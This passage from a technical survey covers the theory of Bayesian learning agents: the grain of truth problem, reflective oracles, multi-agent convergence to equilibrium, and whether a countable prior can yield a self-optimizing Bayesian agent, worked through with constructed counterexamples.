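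BayesExp, Inq and Mentee require a prior with finite entropy, which a countable prior may not have. For example, weights proportional to $1/(k\log^2 k)$, which Ryabko used for prediction, have infinite entropy. Kosoy's theorem requires a finite set of $N$ hypotheses, and its regret bound grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. The theorem about trying everything does not involve a prior.

None of the positive results covers a true environment with prior weight zero, no matter how closely environments with positive weight approximate it. Ryabko's mixtures do cover such cases for prediction under average log loss.

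## When the environment contains other learners

Thompson sampling, Inq and Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent all need the true environment to have positive prior weight. If the environment contains another learning agent, the class of environments covered by the prior must include ones containing that agent, whose behaviour depends on what it believes about the first agent.

The formalism already covers environments that contain other learners, because the rules of a game combined with the policies of all players but one form an ordinary environment for the remaining player. The difficulty is choosing the class of policies each player considers possible. This class must contain the policies that are Bayes-optimal for the other players, given their own beliefs about everyone else. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs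 over that same class.

### Two Bayesians in one game

AIXI's class of environments does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the first one's class.

The same happens in a version of Matching Pennies with the class of all computable policies. Player 1 gets 1 if the two choices match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Each player knows the rules and gives positive weight to every computable policy the other might follow. The economist John Nachbar gave a more general form of the argument behind this result in a 1996 draft of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*.

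If player 1's Bayes-optimal policy were deterministic and computable, a program could run that policy and always choose the other side of the coin. Player 1's class would therefore contain an opponent that wins every round. Against this opponent, player 1's forecasts would converge to the truth, and it would eventually expect its policy to earn almost nothing. But a fair coin toss earns 1/2 per round on average against any opponent, so the policy could not be Bayes-optimal.

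Randomising does not help, because any computable randomised policy that is Bayes-optimal can be turned into a computable deterministic policy that is also Bayes-optimal. A program can find an action that the randomised policy might take at each step, and always taking such an action is still Bayes-optimal. Each player's Bayes-optimal policy is therefore uncomputable and outside the other's class.

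Adding the missing policies to the class does not solve the problem. If player 2 gives some weight to player 1's policy, player 2's mixture changes, and its best response may change too. Player 1 must then add the new response, which may change player 1's own policy again. The class has to be large enough from the start to contain the best responses to beliefs over its policies.

### What a grain of truth gives

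*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if the players' beliefs do include the truth. The players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, see every move and maximise expected reward under their beliefs about the others' strategies. The result holds if each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others really use (the "grain of truth"). It also holds under the weaker condition in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, that the true play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs.

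Each player's forecasts of the game then converge to the truth. Since the players respond optimally to these nearly correct forecasts, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

Small classes can satisfy the condition. One example in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The class includes the case where $t$ is infinite, a strategy that never defects first. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects, so defecting is the best response. Before that, the best plan is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon. This plan is in the class whatever the prior. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note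 in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding Tit-for-Tat moves the Bayes-optimal policy outside the class.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers only the moves that players make, so their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can stay wrong. Suppose, with the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects) and a discount factor of 0.9, that each player defects until the other cooperates, then cooperates for as long as the other does. Each player's prior gives this strategy a weight of 0.001 and permanent defection nearly all the rest. A little weight also goes to players who start cooperating unprovoked, which makes the strategy a best response.

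Offering to cooperate would lose 1 against a permanent defector and gain 17 in total discounted reward against the strategy the other player actually follows. The expected gain is 0.017 and the expected loss is about 1, so neither player ever makes the offer. Permanent defection by both is a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem holds. But each player gets 10 in total and would have got 27 by making the offer. A grain of truth therefore does not guarantee that a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal, even in a game whose rules it knows.

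### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar argued that the players' beliefs cannot easily satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, because each player's optimal strategy tends to be one that the other has not learned to predict.

In one of his examples, each player in Matching Pennies assumes the other uses one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round. A player who gives all three positive probability can learn to predict any of them. But the best response is to choose a side in the first round and then exploit what the other player did, which none of the three strategies does.

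Suppose both players start with heads. Player 1 wants to match, so it plays heads again. Player 2 wants to differ, so it switches to tails. Player 1 has now seen one head and one tail, which rules out every hypothesis except the coin toss. Every choice is equally good against a coin toss, so player 1 may keep playing heads forever. It then loses every round from the second on, while expecting to win half of them.

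Nachbar proved a general version for sets of strategies that meet a condition he calls neutrality. Roughly, such a set does not depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes trivial variants of its members. For every strategy that randomises, it also includes a deterministic strategy that the randomising one might produce. In Matching Pennies and several other games, no beliefs let both players predict every strategy in such a set and also find a best response inside it. Adding more complicated strategies to the set makes the best response even more complicated, and if the set contains all strategies, no player can learn to predict them all. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a larger class of games.

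However, players can converge without being able to predict every strategy in the set. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that they only need to be able to learn optimal play, and that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid the conflict by giving all agents and environments access to a reflective oracle. An oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can query for answers it might be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, including those of programs that query the same oracle.

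A query is the question of whether a program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction $p$. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$. In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If $T$ always produces an output, the only such case is when $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$.

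Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

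The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but it can switch from yes to no anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.4, its answers are the same as for a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. In this way, the oracle assigns every program probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 that sum to 1.

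Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues then showed that one of them is limit-computable. This means that an algorithm can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, though we can't tell how close the guesses are. At stage $k$, the algorithm assigns answer probabilities to the first $k$ queries in multiples of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs for $k$ steps and looks for contradictions. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and revises earlier choices. Each stage has only finitely many options, so its choices eventually stop changing.

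### Why the class stays countable

With the oracle fixed, the class consists of one environment for each program that can consult the oracle. There are countably many programs, so the class is countable, as is the class of computable processes. The oracle class contains every computable environment. For any lower semicomputable prior, it also contains its own Bayesian mixture, because a program with access to the oracle can generate the mixture.

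The Bayes-optimal policy is available too. After a given history, let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the highest expected values after actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An agent can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must say yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. Ties like this can keep an ordinary program from ever choosing. The oracle removes this obstacle, and an agent's class can therefore contain environments with other Bayesian agents of equal power.

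Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because it requires that, for every policy that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions the randomising policy might take. This class contains a randomising policy that, at step $t$, asks the oracle what the $t$-th program on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so at some step it takes an action that the randomising policy never takes there.

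Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. Rational players of Matching Pennies randomise only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. Adding small random real numbers to the payoffs almost always removes such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* replies that a countable class does not allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the values enough to create exact ties. The reply is valid, but the solution then depends on exact equality between values, which a designer could not expect to hold if there were small errors in measuring payoffs.

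### Known and unknown games

Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor wrote that 2025 paper to complete and extend the 2016 solution. The 2016 paper stated that convergence for Bayesian players followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues found that it neither constructed the required class of policies nor proved the claim.

The class contains a policy $\zeta$ that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any given member gives it. The fraction may depend on the member but not on the sequence. Each player models every opponent as $\zeta$ and plays a best response computed with the oracle. In any computable, infinitely repeated game, play then comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, with probability 1. The players must know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, but they don't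 need to know that the others are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed. In Matching Pennies with a discount factor close to 0, both players end up choosing heads about half the time.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough for Bayes-optimal agents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example in which player 1 of Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 earns 2/3 per round on average and player 2 earns 1/3. Either could earn 1 in every round by changing its policy. But each has a dogmatic prior that favours its current policy, so neither changes, even though both priors give positive weight to the true environment.

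Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class, so it succeeds in this setting as long as the class contains the true environment. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with access to the oracle can run Thompson sampling over the class, so the environment may contain other Thompson sampling agents. For every computable game and every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1. The players need not know the rules or even that other players exist, and the game may be one endless interaction rather than a repeated one.

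The proof requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can calculate to any chosen accuracy. AIXI's usual weights, proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, do not meet this condition. As with asymptotic optimality in general, an agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy the theorem.

The same construction solves part of the problem with Self-AIXI, whose guarantee assumes that its own policy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle class contains such a policy, but they do not prove the assumption of off-policy sensibility.

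### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent is part of what it has beliefs about. Its prior covers "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. Universes, unlike environments, may disagree about what the agent will do, so its own action $a$ is evidence and changes the weight of a universe $\lambda$:

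$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all universes in the class. The mixture must give every history positive probability, because otherwise the update would be undefined for some actions.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used above. It gives equal weight to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Conditioning on its own cooperation leaves only the first universe, so it expects 3 from cooperating. Conditioning on defection leaves only the second, so it expects 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates. An ordinary Bayesian agent thinks its opponent cooperates with a probability $c$ that does not depend on its own choice. It expects $3c$ from cooperating and $1+4c$ from defecting, so it defects.

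The paper proves that if the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the truth. Several such agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true relations between the agents requires further conditions. A best response to subjective beliefs may not earn the highest reward actually attainable.

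To obtain the grain of truth, the paper extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes. It also proves that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own class can consult. With either one, the class includes all computable universes and universes with other agents of the same kind. An ordinary mixture of lower semicomputable universes would not be enough. The paper cites Wyeth and Hutter's work on joint AIXI, an agent that plans with such a mixture but lies outside its own class and fails to learn from certain uncomputable sequences of actions and percepts.

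### One oracle for everyone

Wyeth and colleagues call it critical that all players use the same reflective oracle, but find this assumption hard to justify for real agents. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also observe that every probability law is computable with some reflective oracle. The union of the classes for all possible oracles is therefore uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to everything an agent with an unknown oracle might do.

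A countable class can contain the true environment if the other learners are computable, or if they are computable with the same oracle that defines the class. If a Bayesian agent gives that environment positive prior weight, its forecasts converge along the history it produces. This convergence is enough for play to approach equilibrium in a known repeated game, but it does not guarantee optimal play in an unknown one.

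## Does an optimal learner imply an optimal countable prior?

No one appears to have published a direct answer to Ryabko's question as of December 2026. Existing theorems settle some readings of it, and short arguments settle others. In this section, a learner is optimal if it is self-optimizing, meaning it reaches the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of the class. The answer then depends on the class, on what the Bayesian maximises and on which environments its prior may include. Arguments below without a named author are elementary constructions, not published results.

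| Class | What the Bayesian maximises | Prior | Is such a Bayesian optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Long-run average reward itself | Any prior on the class | Yes, trivially, for at least one Bayes-optimal policy |
| Countable | Total reward, with a separate policy for each lifespan | Any positive weights | Yes, if any learner is |
| Countable | Discounted reward, with a single policy | Any prior on the class | Not always |
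| Uncountable, with traps | Total or discounted reward | Countable, on the class | Not always, even where a spread-out prior works |
| Any class with a deterministic optimal policy | Total or discounted reward | May include environments outside the class | Yes, but cheaply |
| Uncountable and value-stable | Total reward, with a separate policy for each lifespan | Countable, on the class | Yes in some cases, otherwise unsettled |

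### Maximising the long-run average itself

Suppose the Bayesian maximises the prior-weighted limiting average $\sum_\nu w(\nu)V(\nu,\pi)$. By definition, no policy's average exceeds $V^*_\nu$ in any environment $\nu$, and a self-optimizing policy reaches $V^*_\nu$ in all of them, so it maximises the sum whatever the weights. The answer to Ryabko's question is therefore yes, but the same policy is Bayes-optimal for every prior on the class, so choosing a prior doesn't help anyone find it.

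Other Bayes-optimal policies for the same prior may fail. Ryabko describes an uncountable class of binary sequences, each with fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros among its first $n$ symbols. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each symbol it guesses correctly and 0 for each error. Always guessing 1 gives a long-run average reward of 1 on every sequence in the class.

Any countable prior gives no weight to some sequence $y$ in the class. An agent can guess the opposite of $y$'s next symbol for as long as the data agree with $y$, and guess 1 after the first disagreement. Every sequence with positive weight first differs from $y$ after finitely many steps, and finitely many errors don't change the limiting average, so the agent's average is 1 on each of these sequences. The agent is therefore Bayes-optimal, even though it is wrong at every step on $y$.

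For discounted value, *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a related result. If a policy is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a countable class, its value under any mixture of the class also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value. After any history $h$, the gap under the mixture is at most the posterior-weighted average of the gaps in the individual environments:

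$$V^*_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\xi(h)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\bigl(V^*_\nu(h)-V^\pi_\nu(h)\bigr).$$

Environments in which the gap stays above $\varepsilon$ along the agent's history lose their posterior weight, so an asymptotically optimal agent such as Inq eventually does almost as well under the mixture as the Bayes-optimal agent. But Orseau's theorem gives Bayes-optimal policies that are not asymptotically optimal.

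### Countable classes

When a Bayesian plans for a finite lifespan and an optimal learner exists, Hutter's theorem for finite lifespans implies that every prior with positive weights is optimal, not just one.

The same holds for discounting if the agent may use a different policy for each discount factor $\gamma$. *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* calls a class learnable if some family of policies has regret tending to 0 in every environment as $\gamma$ tends to 1. Regret is the policy's normalised discounted loss minus the smallest such loss any policy can achieve in that environment. If a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior with positive weights learn it too. The argument is the same as Hutter's, with $\gamma$ tending to 1 instead of the lifespan growing.

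With a single policy and a fixed $\gamma$, the answer can be no even for two environments. Take the earlier levers, where the right one pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the left one with probability 0.8 or 0.3. A self-optimizing policy exists, since an agent can keep trying both levers more and more rarely. Let $\gamma=0.99$, and let $q$ be the Bayesian's current weight on 0.8. If it pulls the left lever, it expects $0.3+0.5q$ from that pull. Afterwards it can't expect more than an agent that has just learned the truth, which averages $0.5+0.3q$. The value of pulling the left lever is therefore at most

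$$0.01(0.3+0.5q)+0.99(0.5+0.3q)=0.498+0.302q,$$

which is less than 0.5 if $q$ is below 0.0066. Starting from equal weights, five failures in a row on the left lever reduce $q$ to about 0.002. If the true probability is 0.8, the first five pulls all fail with probability $0.2^5=0.00032$, and the agent then pulls the right lever forever.

Other positive weights change how many failures it takes for the agent to give up, but the probability that it gives up stays above 0. A prior with all its weight on one environment fails in the other. So no prior on this class makes the discounted Bayesian agent self-optimizing. Letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 solves the problem, because the probability of giving up then tends to 0.

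### Wald's complete class theorem

For a finite class and a fixed discount, a prior can still provide a different guarantee. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied when one can consider only Bayesian decision rules without losing anything. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives the geometric idea behind his complete class theorem. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes his version for sequential problems, in which a statistician decides after each observation whether to stop or continue.

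Given a finite class of environments $\nu_1,\ldots,\nu_N$, each policy $\pi$ can be represented by the point $(V^\pi_{\nu_1},\ldots,V^\pi_{\nu_N})$, whose coordinates are its discounted values from the start. If an agent tosses a coin before the first step to choose between two policies, its point lies on the line segment between their points, so the set of all points is convex. The coin toss does not enlarge the set of policies, because action probabilities that depend on the history can reproduce its effect.

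The set is also closed and bounded. If there are finitely many actions and observations, the policies form a compact set, and *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* shows that discounted value is a continuous function of the policy. Two policies that nearly agree on all short histories have nearly the same value, because discounting gives later rewards little weight.

Given any learner, we can choose a policy with the largest sum of values among those that do at least as well as the learner in every environment. No policy improves on the chosen one in every environment, so the convex set does not meet the region of points that are better in every coordinate. A hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients cannot be negative, and after scaling they sum to 1, so they form a prior. The chosen policy has the highest prior-weighted value of all policies, so it is Bayes-optimal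 for that prior.

For every learner in a finite class, then, some Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a discounted value in every environment. But other policies may also be Bayes-optimal under the same prior. Suppose the agent on the ledge leaves at step 10 with probability 0.3. From then on, it expects 0.35 per cycle in the pit and 0.65 in the garden. With equal weights on the two environments, the average is 0.5 whatever the probability of leaving, so all the other policies are optimal under this prior too.

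Wald's theorem is consistent with the two-lever failure because it compares discounted values measured from the start. An agent that never stops testing the left lever gives up some discounted reward. A Bayes-optimal policy can match or exceed that agent's discounted value in both environments and still have a small probability of ending up with the worse lever.

For larger classes, complete class theorems usually need further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* proves a version that requires a compact class, risks that vary continuously over it and a set of attainable risks that is closed from below, and the resulting prior may be spread out. Ryabko shows that a countable mixture can match any predictor's average log loss, and he interprets this result as a complete class theorem that needs no such conditions.

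### A betting game with permanent losses

The next example shows that this stronger result does not hold for agents. Each infinite string of bits $x_1,x_2,\ldots$ defines one environment, in which the reward is 1/2 per step unless a bet changes it. At step $T_k=2^{2^k}$, for $k=1,2,\ldots$, the agent can pass, bet that $x_k$ is 0 or bet that it is 1. It then sees $x_k$, even if it passed. After a correct bet, the reward is 1 for $\lfloor T_k/(k+1)\rfloor$ steps, starting at step $T_k$. After a wrong bet, the reward is 0 forever.

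| Bet | Step | Length of the bonus | Approximate chance of error below which betting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 256 | 64 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 13,107 | 0.14 |

An agent that always passes has an average of 1/2 in every environment, and no policy has a higher long-run average. An agent that wins every bet gains little, because each bonus lasts for a smaller fraction of the elapsed time than the one before, and the next bet comes only at step $T_k^2$. At the end of the $k$th bonus, the bonuses have raised the average by about $1/(2(k+2))$, which tends to 0. An agent that loses a single bet has a long-run average of 0. Always passing is therefore self-optimizing.

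Suppose a Bayesian weights the reward at step $t$ by $1/(t(t+1))$, so its horizon grows in proportion to its age. At step $T_k$, a bonus of $L$ steps accounts for a share $B=L/(T_k+L)$ of the remaining weight, or about $1/(k+2)$. If the bet is wrong with probability $g$, then, ignoring later bets, betting is worth $(1-g)(1+B)/2$ and passing is worth $1/2$.

For the third bet, $B=64/320=0.2$. If $g=0.05$, betting is worth 0.57, or 1.14 times as much as passing. If $g=0.5$, betting is worth 0.30, or 0.6 times as much. The break-even point is $g=1/6$, and in general it is close to $1/(k+3)$.

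Later bets hardly change this comparison. The agent sees the bit whatever it does, so after a correct bet it has the same information and the same later options as after passing. A correct bet therefore gains exactly $B/2$ compared with passing. A wrong bet loses at most $1/2+1/(2T_k)$, because everything from the next bet on carries only a share $1/T_k$ of the remaining weight. Betting is strictly better than passing if

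$$(1-g)\frac B2>g\Bigl(\frac12+\frac1{2T_k}\Bigr),$$

and this holds for every $k$ if $g\le 1/(2(k+3))$, even after rounding the length of the bonus down.

### Why every countable prior fails

A countable prior on this class gives some string $d$ a positive weight $w$. Let $g_k$ be the probability, according to the mixture, that bit $k$ will differ from $d$ after the first $k-1$ bits have agreed with it. The mixture gives the first $n$ bits of $d$ a probability of at least $w$, so

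$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-g_k)\ge w\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}g_k\le\ln\frac1w .$$

For $w=0.001$, the sum is at most 6.9. But the thresholds $1/(2(k+3))$ have an infinite sum, so $g_k$ must be at or below its threshold for infinitely many $k$.

Take one such $k$, and suppose the first $k-1$ bits have agreed with $d$. If the agent has not yet lost a bet, it bets that bit $k$ will also agree. The class contains a string that agrees with $d$ up to bit $k-1$ and differs at bit $k$, and in that environment the agent loses everything. If the agent has already lost a bet along $d$, it fails in the environment of $d$. In both cases its average tends to 0, whereas always passing would have given it 1/2.

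The uniform prior, under which every bit is an independent fair coin toss, avoids this. The chance of error is always 1/2, so betting is never worthwhile and the Bayes-optimal agent always passes. A Bayesian learner can therefore be optimal in every environment of the class, but not with a countable prior on the class. The uniform prior gives every string weight 0, which is why the agent never becomes confident enough to bet.

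A Bayesian that plans for a fixed lifespan fails on this class too. With a lifespan of $2T_k$, the agent has no later bets to consider at step $T_k$, and it bets whenever $g_k$ is at or below the same threshold. One can build a string on which such agents fail repeatedly. The string copies one with positive weight until a $k$ where $g_k$ meets this condition, and there it takes the opposite bit. It then copies another string with positive weight that begins with the bits chosen so far, until the next such $k$, and so on. For infinitely many lifespans $2T_k$, the agent earns nothing in the second half of its life, and its average is about 1/4 below the best. If at some point no string with positive weight begins with the chosen bits, the agent was certain that the last of them would be the other bit. It therefore bets on that other bit for every lifespan that reaches the bet, unless it has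 already lost one.

With the discounted planner, the answer is no even for a countable class, such as the strings with finitely many ones. Every prior on this class is countable. The failing string can continue with zeros after it leaves $d$, so it belongs to the class, and no prior on the class makes this planner self-optimizing. Hutter's theorem still applies to the planner with a fixed lifespan. As the lifespan grows, the bonus from any given bet stays the same but the loss from a wrong bet grows, so an agent with a long enough lifespan passes unless it is certain.

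These are all failures only if we count lasting damage. Even an agent that bets at random is asymptotically optimal in this class, because after a wrong bet it can get nothing better than 0.

### The same strings as a prediction problem

For any one lifespan, a finite prior is enough in the betting game. If the lifespan includes $k$ bets, the prior can give equal weight to $2^k$ strings, one for each possible beginning. The Bayesian then considers both values of each bit equally likely, as under the uniform prior. The difficulty is finding one countable prior that works for all lifespans.

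In prediction, Ryabko solves the corresponding problem by mixing the priors for different lengths. Here one can write the mixture explicitly. Let $P_k$ give equal weight to the $2^k$ strings with arbitrary bits up to position $k$ and only zeros afterwards. Mix $P_1,P_2,\ldots$ with weights of about $0.61/k^2$. This mixture gives every string of $k$ bits a probability of at least $0.61\cdot2^{-k}/k^2$, so its log loss is at most $k+2\log k+0.72$ bits.

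The uniform predictor loses exactly $k$ bits, and no predictor can guarantee a smaller loss on every string. Over 1,000 bits, the countable prior therefore loses at most about 21 bits more than the best guarantee. Ryabko's bound shows that every class of processes has a countable prior that loses at most about $8\log n$ bits more than the best guarantee for that class.

In the betting game, an agent with the same prior and the discount $1/(t(t+1))$ loses everything in every environment whose string begins with 001. It passes at the first bet, where both bits are equally likely. After the first 0, the probability that the second bit is 1 is about 0.196, just above the break-even point of 0.192, so the agent passes again. After the second 0, the probability that the third bit is 1 falls to about 0.075, well below the break-even point of 1/6, so the agent bets on 0 and loses when the bit is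 1.

The predictor loses 3.7 bits when the third bit turns out to be 1, which hardly matters over a long run. Its guarantee limits its total loss, so it can occasionally be confident and wrong without violating the guarantee. In the betting game, one confident mistake is enough to ruin the agent's long-run average.

### Priors that include other environments

Ryabko's mixtures contain only members of the class. If the prior may also include other environments, adding one is enough to solve the betting game. This environment has the same rules, but a fair coin toss determines each bit when its turn comes. An agent that puts all its weight on this environment has a countable prior and always passes. It assigns each history the same probability as an agent with the uniform prior over strings does. Adding the coin-toss environment to the class would change the answer from no to yes.

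This environment is a natural addition because it is an average over the strings in the class. In his 2020 book, Ryabko treats prediction as a game in which an opponent may choose the process at random. He leaves open whether the opponent always has a worst possible distribution, and suggests that such a distribution would be as spread out as possible. In the betting game, the uniform distribution is the worst for the agent, because no policy has an expected discounted value above 1/2 per step against it, while always passing guarantees 1/2 against every string.

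If the additional environments are unrestricted, the answer is yes for any deterministic optimal policy $\pi$, by a variant of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. This prior puts all its weight on one environment, which gives every possible percept with equal probability until the agent departs from $\pi$, and a reward of 0 forever afterwards. As long as some possible reward is positive, a Bayesian agent with this prior must follow $\pi$. But one can write down such a prior only after solving the learning problem. An interesting version of Ryabko's question must therefore restrict the prior, for example to members of the class or averages of them.

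### Thompson sampling in the betting game

If "Bayesian learner" includes Thompson sampling, the uniform prior does not help either. The agent draws a string that agrees with the bits seen so far and follows the policy that would be optimal if that string were the true one, which is to bet on every bit. Each bet is wrong with probability 1/2, so the agent survives ten bets with probability 1/1,024 and eventually loses everything with probability 1, whichever string is true.

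No other prior on the class works for Thompson sampling. For any prior, one can choose a string in which each bit is the less likely one given the bits before it, so the agent loses each bet with probability at least 1/2. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for countable classes, but that criterion does not take these losses into account.

If the prior puts all its weight on the coin-toss environment, however, a Thompson sampling agent always draws that environment and always passes. The uniform prior over strings assigns each history the same probability as this prior does, but leads to the opposite behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent depends only on the mixture, whereas Thompson sampling also depends on which environments make up the mixture. A version of Ryabko's question for Thompson sampling must therefore specify what counts as a single environment.

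### Uncountable value-stable classes

The betting game relies on a loss that lasts forever, and value-stability rules out such losses. A counterexample would need a Bayesian that keeps making mistakes that reduce its reward or never learns about a better option. Ryabko and Hutter's class of all binary sequences does not answer the question, because no learner is optimal in it.

Ryabko's prediction theorem gives a positive answer for one family of value-stable classes. Suppose each environment is a fixed sequence of symbols, the agent earns 1 for each correct guess, and some deterministic policy has a long-run average reward of 1 on every sequence in the class, which may be uncountable. For each $j=1,2,\ldots$, define a predictor that gives the policy's guess probability $1-2^{-j}$ and divides the rest among the other symbols. A mixture of these predictors over all $j$ has average log loss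 tending to 0, because the policy's errors become rare and a large enough $j$ makes the loss on correct guesses arbitrarily small.

By Ryabko's theorem, a countable mixture of sequences in the class then has a vanishing average log loss too. Whenever a Bayesian that guesses the most likely symbol under this mixture is wrong, the log loss is at least one bit, because the true symbol had a probability of at most 1/2. Its share of errors therefore tends to 0. Since guesses do not affect later symbols, guessing the most likely symbol is Bayes-optimal for every lifespan and every discount with positive weights.

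The argument does not extend directly to random sequences. Suppose each symbol is 1 with probability either 0.6 or 0.9, and the sequence of these probabilities can be arbitrary. Always guessing 1 is optimal, but no predictor can learn the probabilities, so the prediction theorem, which requires a successful predictor, does not apply. Every prior on this class still works, because all its members favour 1 at every step. It appears to be an open question whether a countable prior is always enough for guessing random sequences.

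A countable prior can also work for an uncountable class in which the agent has to explore. Suppose the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the left lever pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1. For each positive integer $j$, the prior divides a total weight proportional to $1/j^2$ evenly among a grid of about $2^j$ values of $p$. If the agent lives for $m$ cycles, some grid value $q$ is within about $m^{-0.6}$ of the true $p$ and has a weight of order $m^{-0.6}/\log^2m$. Over $m$ pulls, the total variation distance between the distributions of histories under $p$ and $q$ is at most of order $m^{-0.1}$, so the agent earns almost the same reward per cycle under both.

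Hutter's bound applies to $q$ because $q$ has positive weight. Standard bandit algorithms lose about $(\log m)/\delta$ in total reward when the levers differ by $\delta$, and never more than $\delta m$. The loss averaged over this prior is of order $\log^2m$, or $(\log^2m)/m$ per cycle. Dividing by the weight of $q$ gives a bound of order $m^{-0.4}\log^4m$ on the Bayesian's average shortfall. This bound tends to 0, so the Bayes-optimal sequence is self-optimizing for every $p$, including the values with no weight.

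The same method fails with two unknown levers. A nearby pair of grid values has a weight of only about $m^{-1.2}$, and dividing by this weight makes the bound grow with $m$. The bound is then too weak to show whether the Bayesian fails. Learners exist for all bandits of this kind, and for all finite ergodic Markov decision processes, but no published theorem appears to establish whether a Bayes-optimal agent with a countable prior can match these learners for every real-valued choice of the probabilities.

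Ryabko gives a sufficient condition for prediction in cases like these. If a class has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member in asymptotic average divergence, any positive weights on that subset give a successful predictor. The corresponding condition for agents could use Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag's distance between environments, the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. The betting game does not satisfy this condition, because any two different strings are at least 1/2 apart. A bet on a bit where they differ is right in one environment and fatal in the other.

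It also appears to be an open question whether this condition and value-stability together are enough for a countable prior to work. A proof would have to replace the factor $1/w(\mu)$ in Hutter's bound, because that factor is infinite when the prior gives the true environment zero weight.
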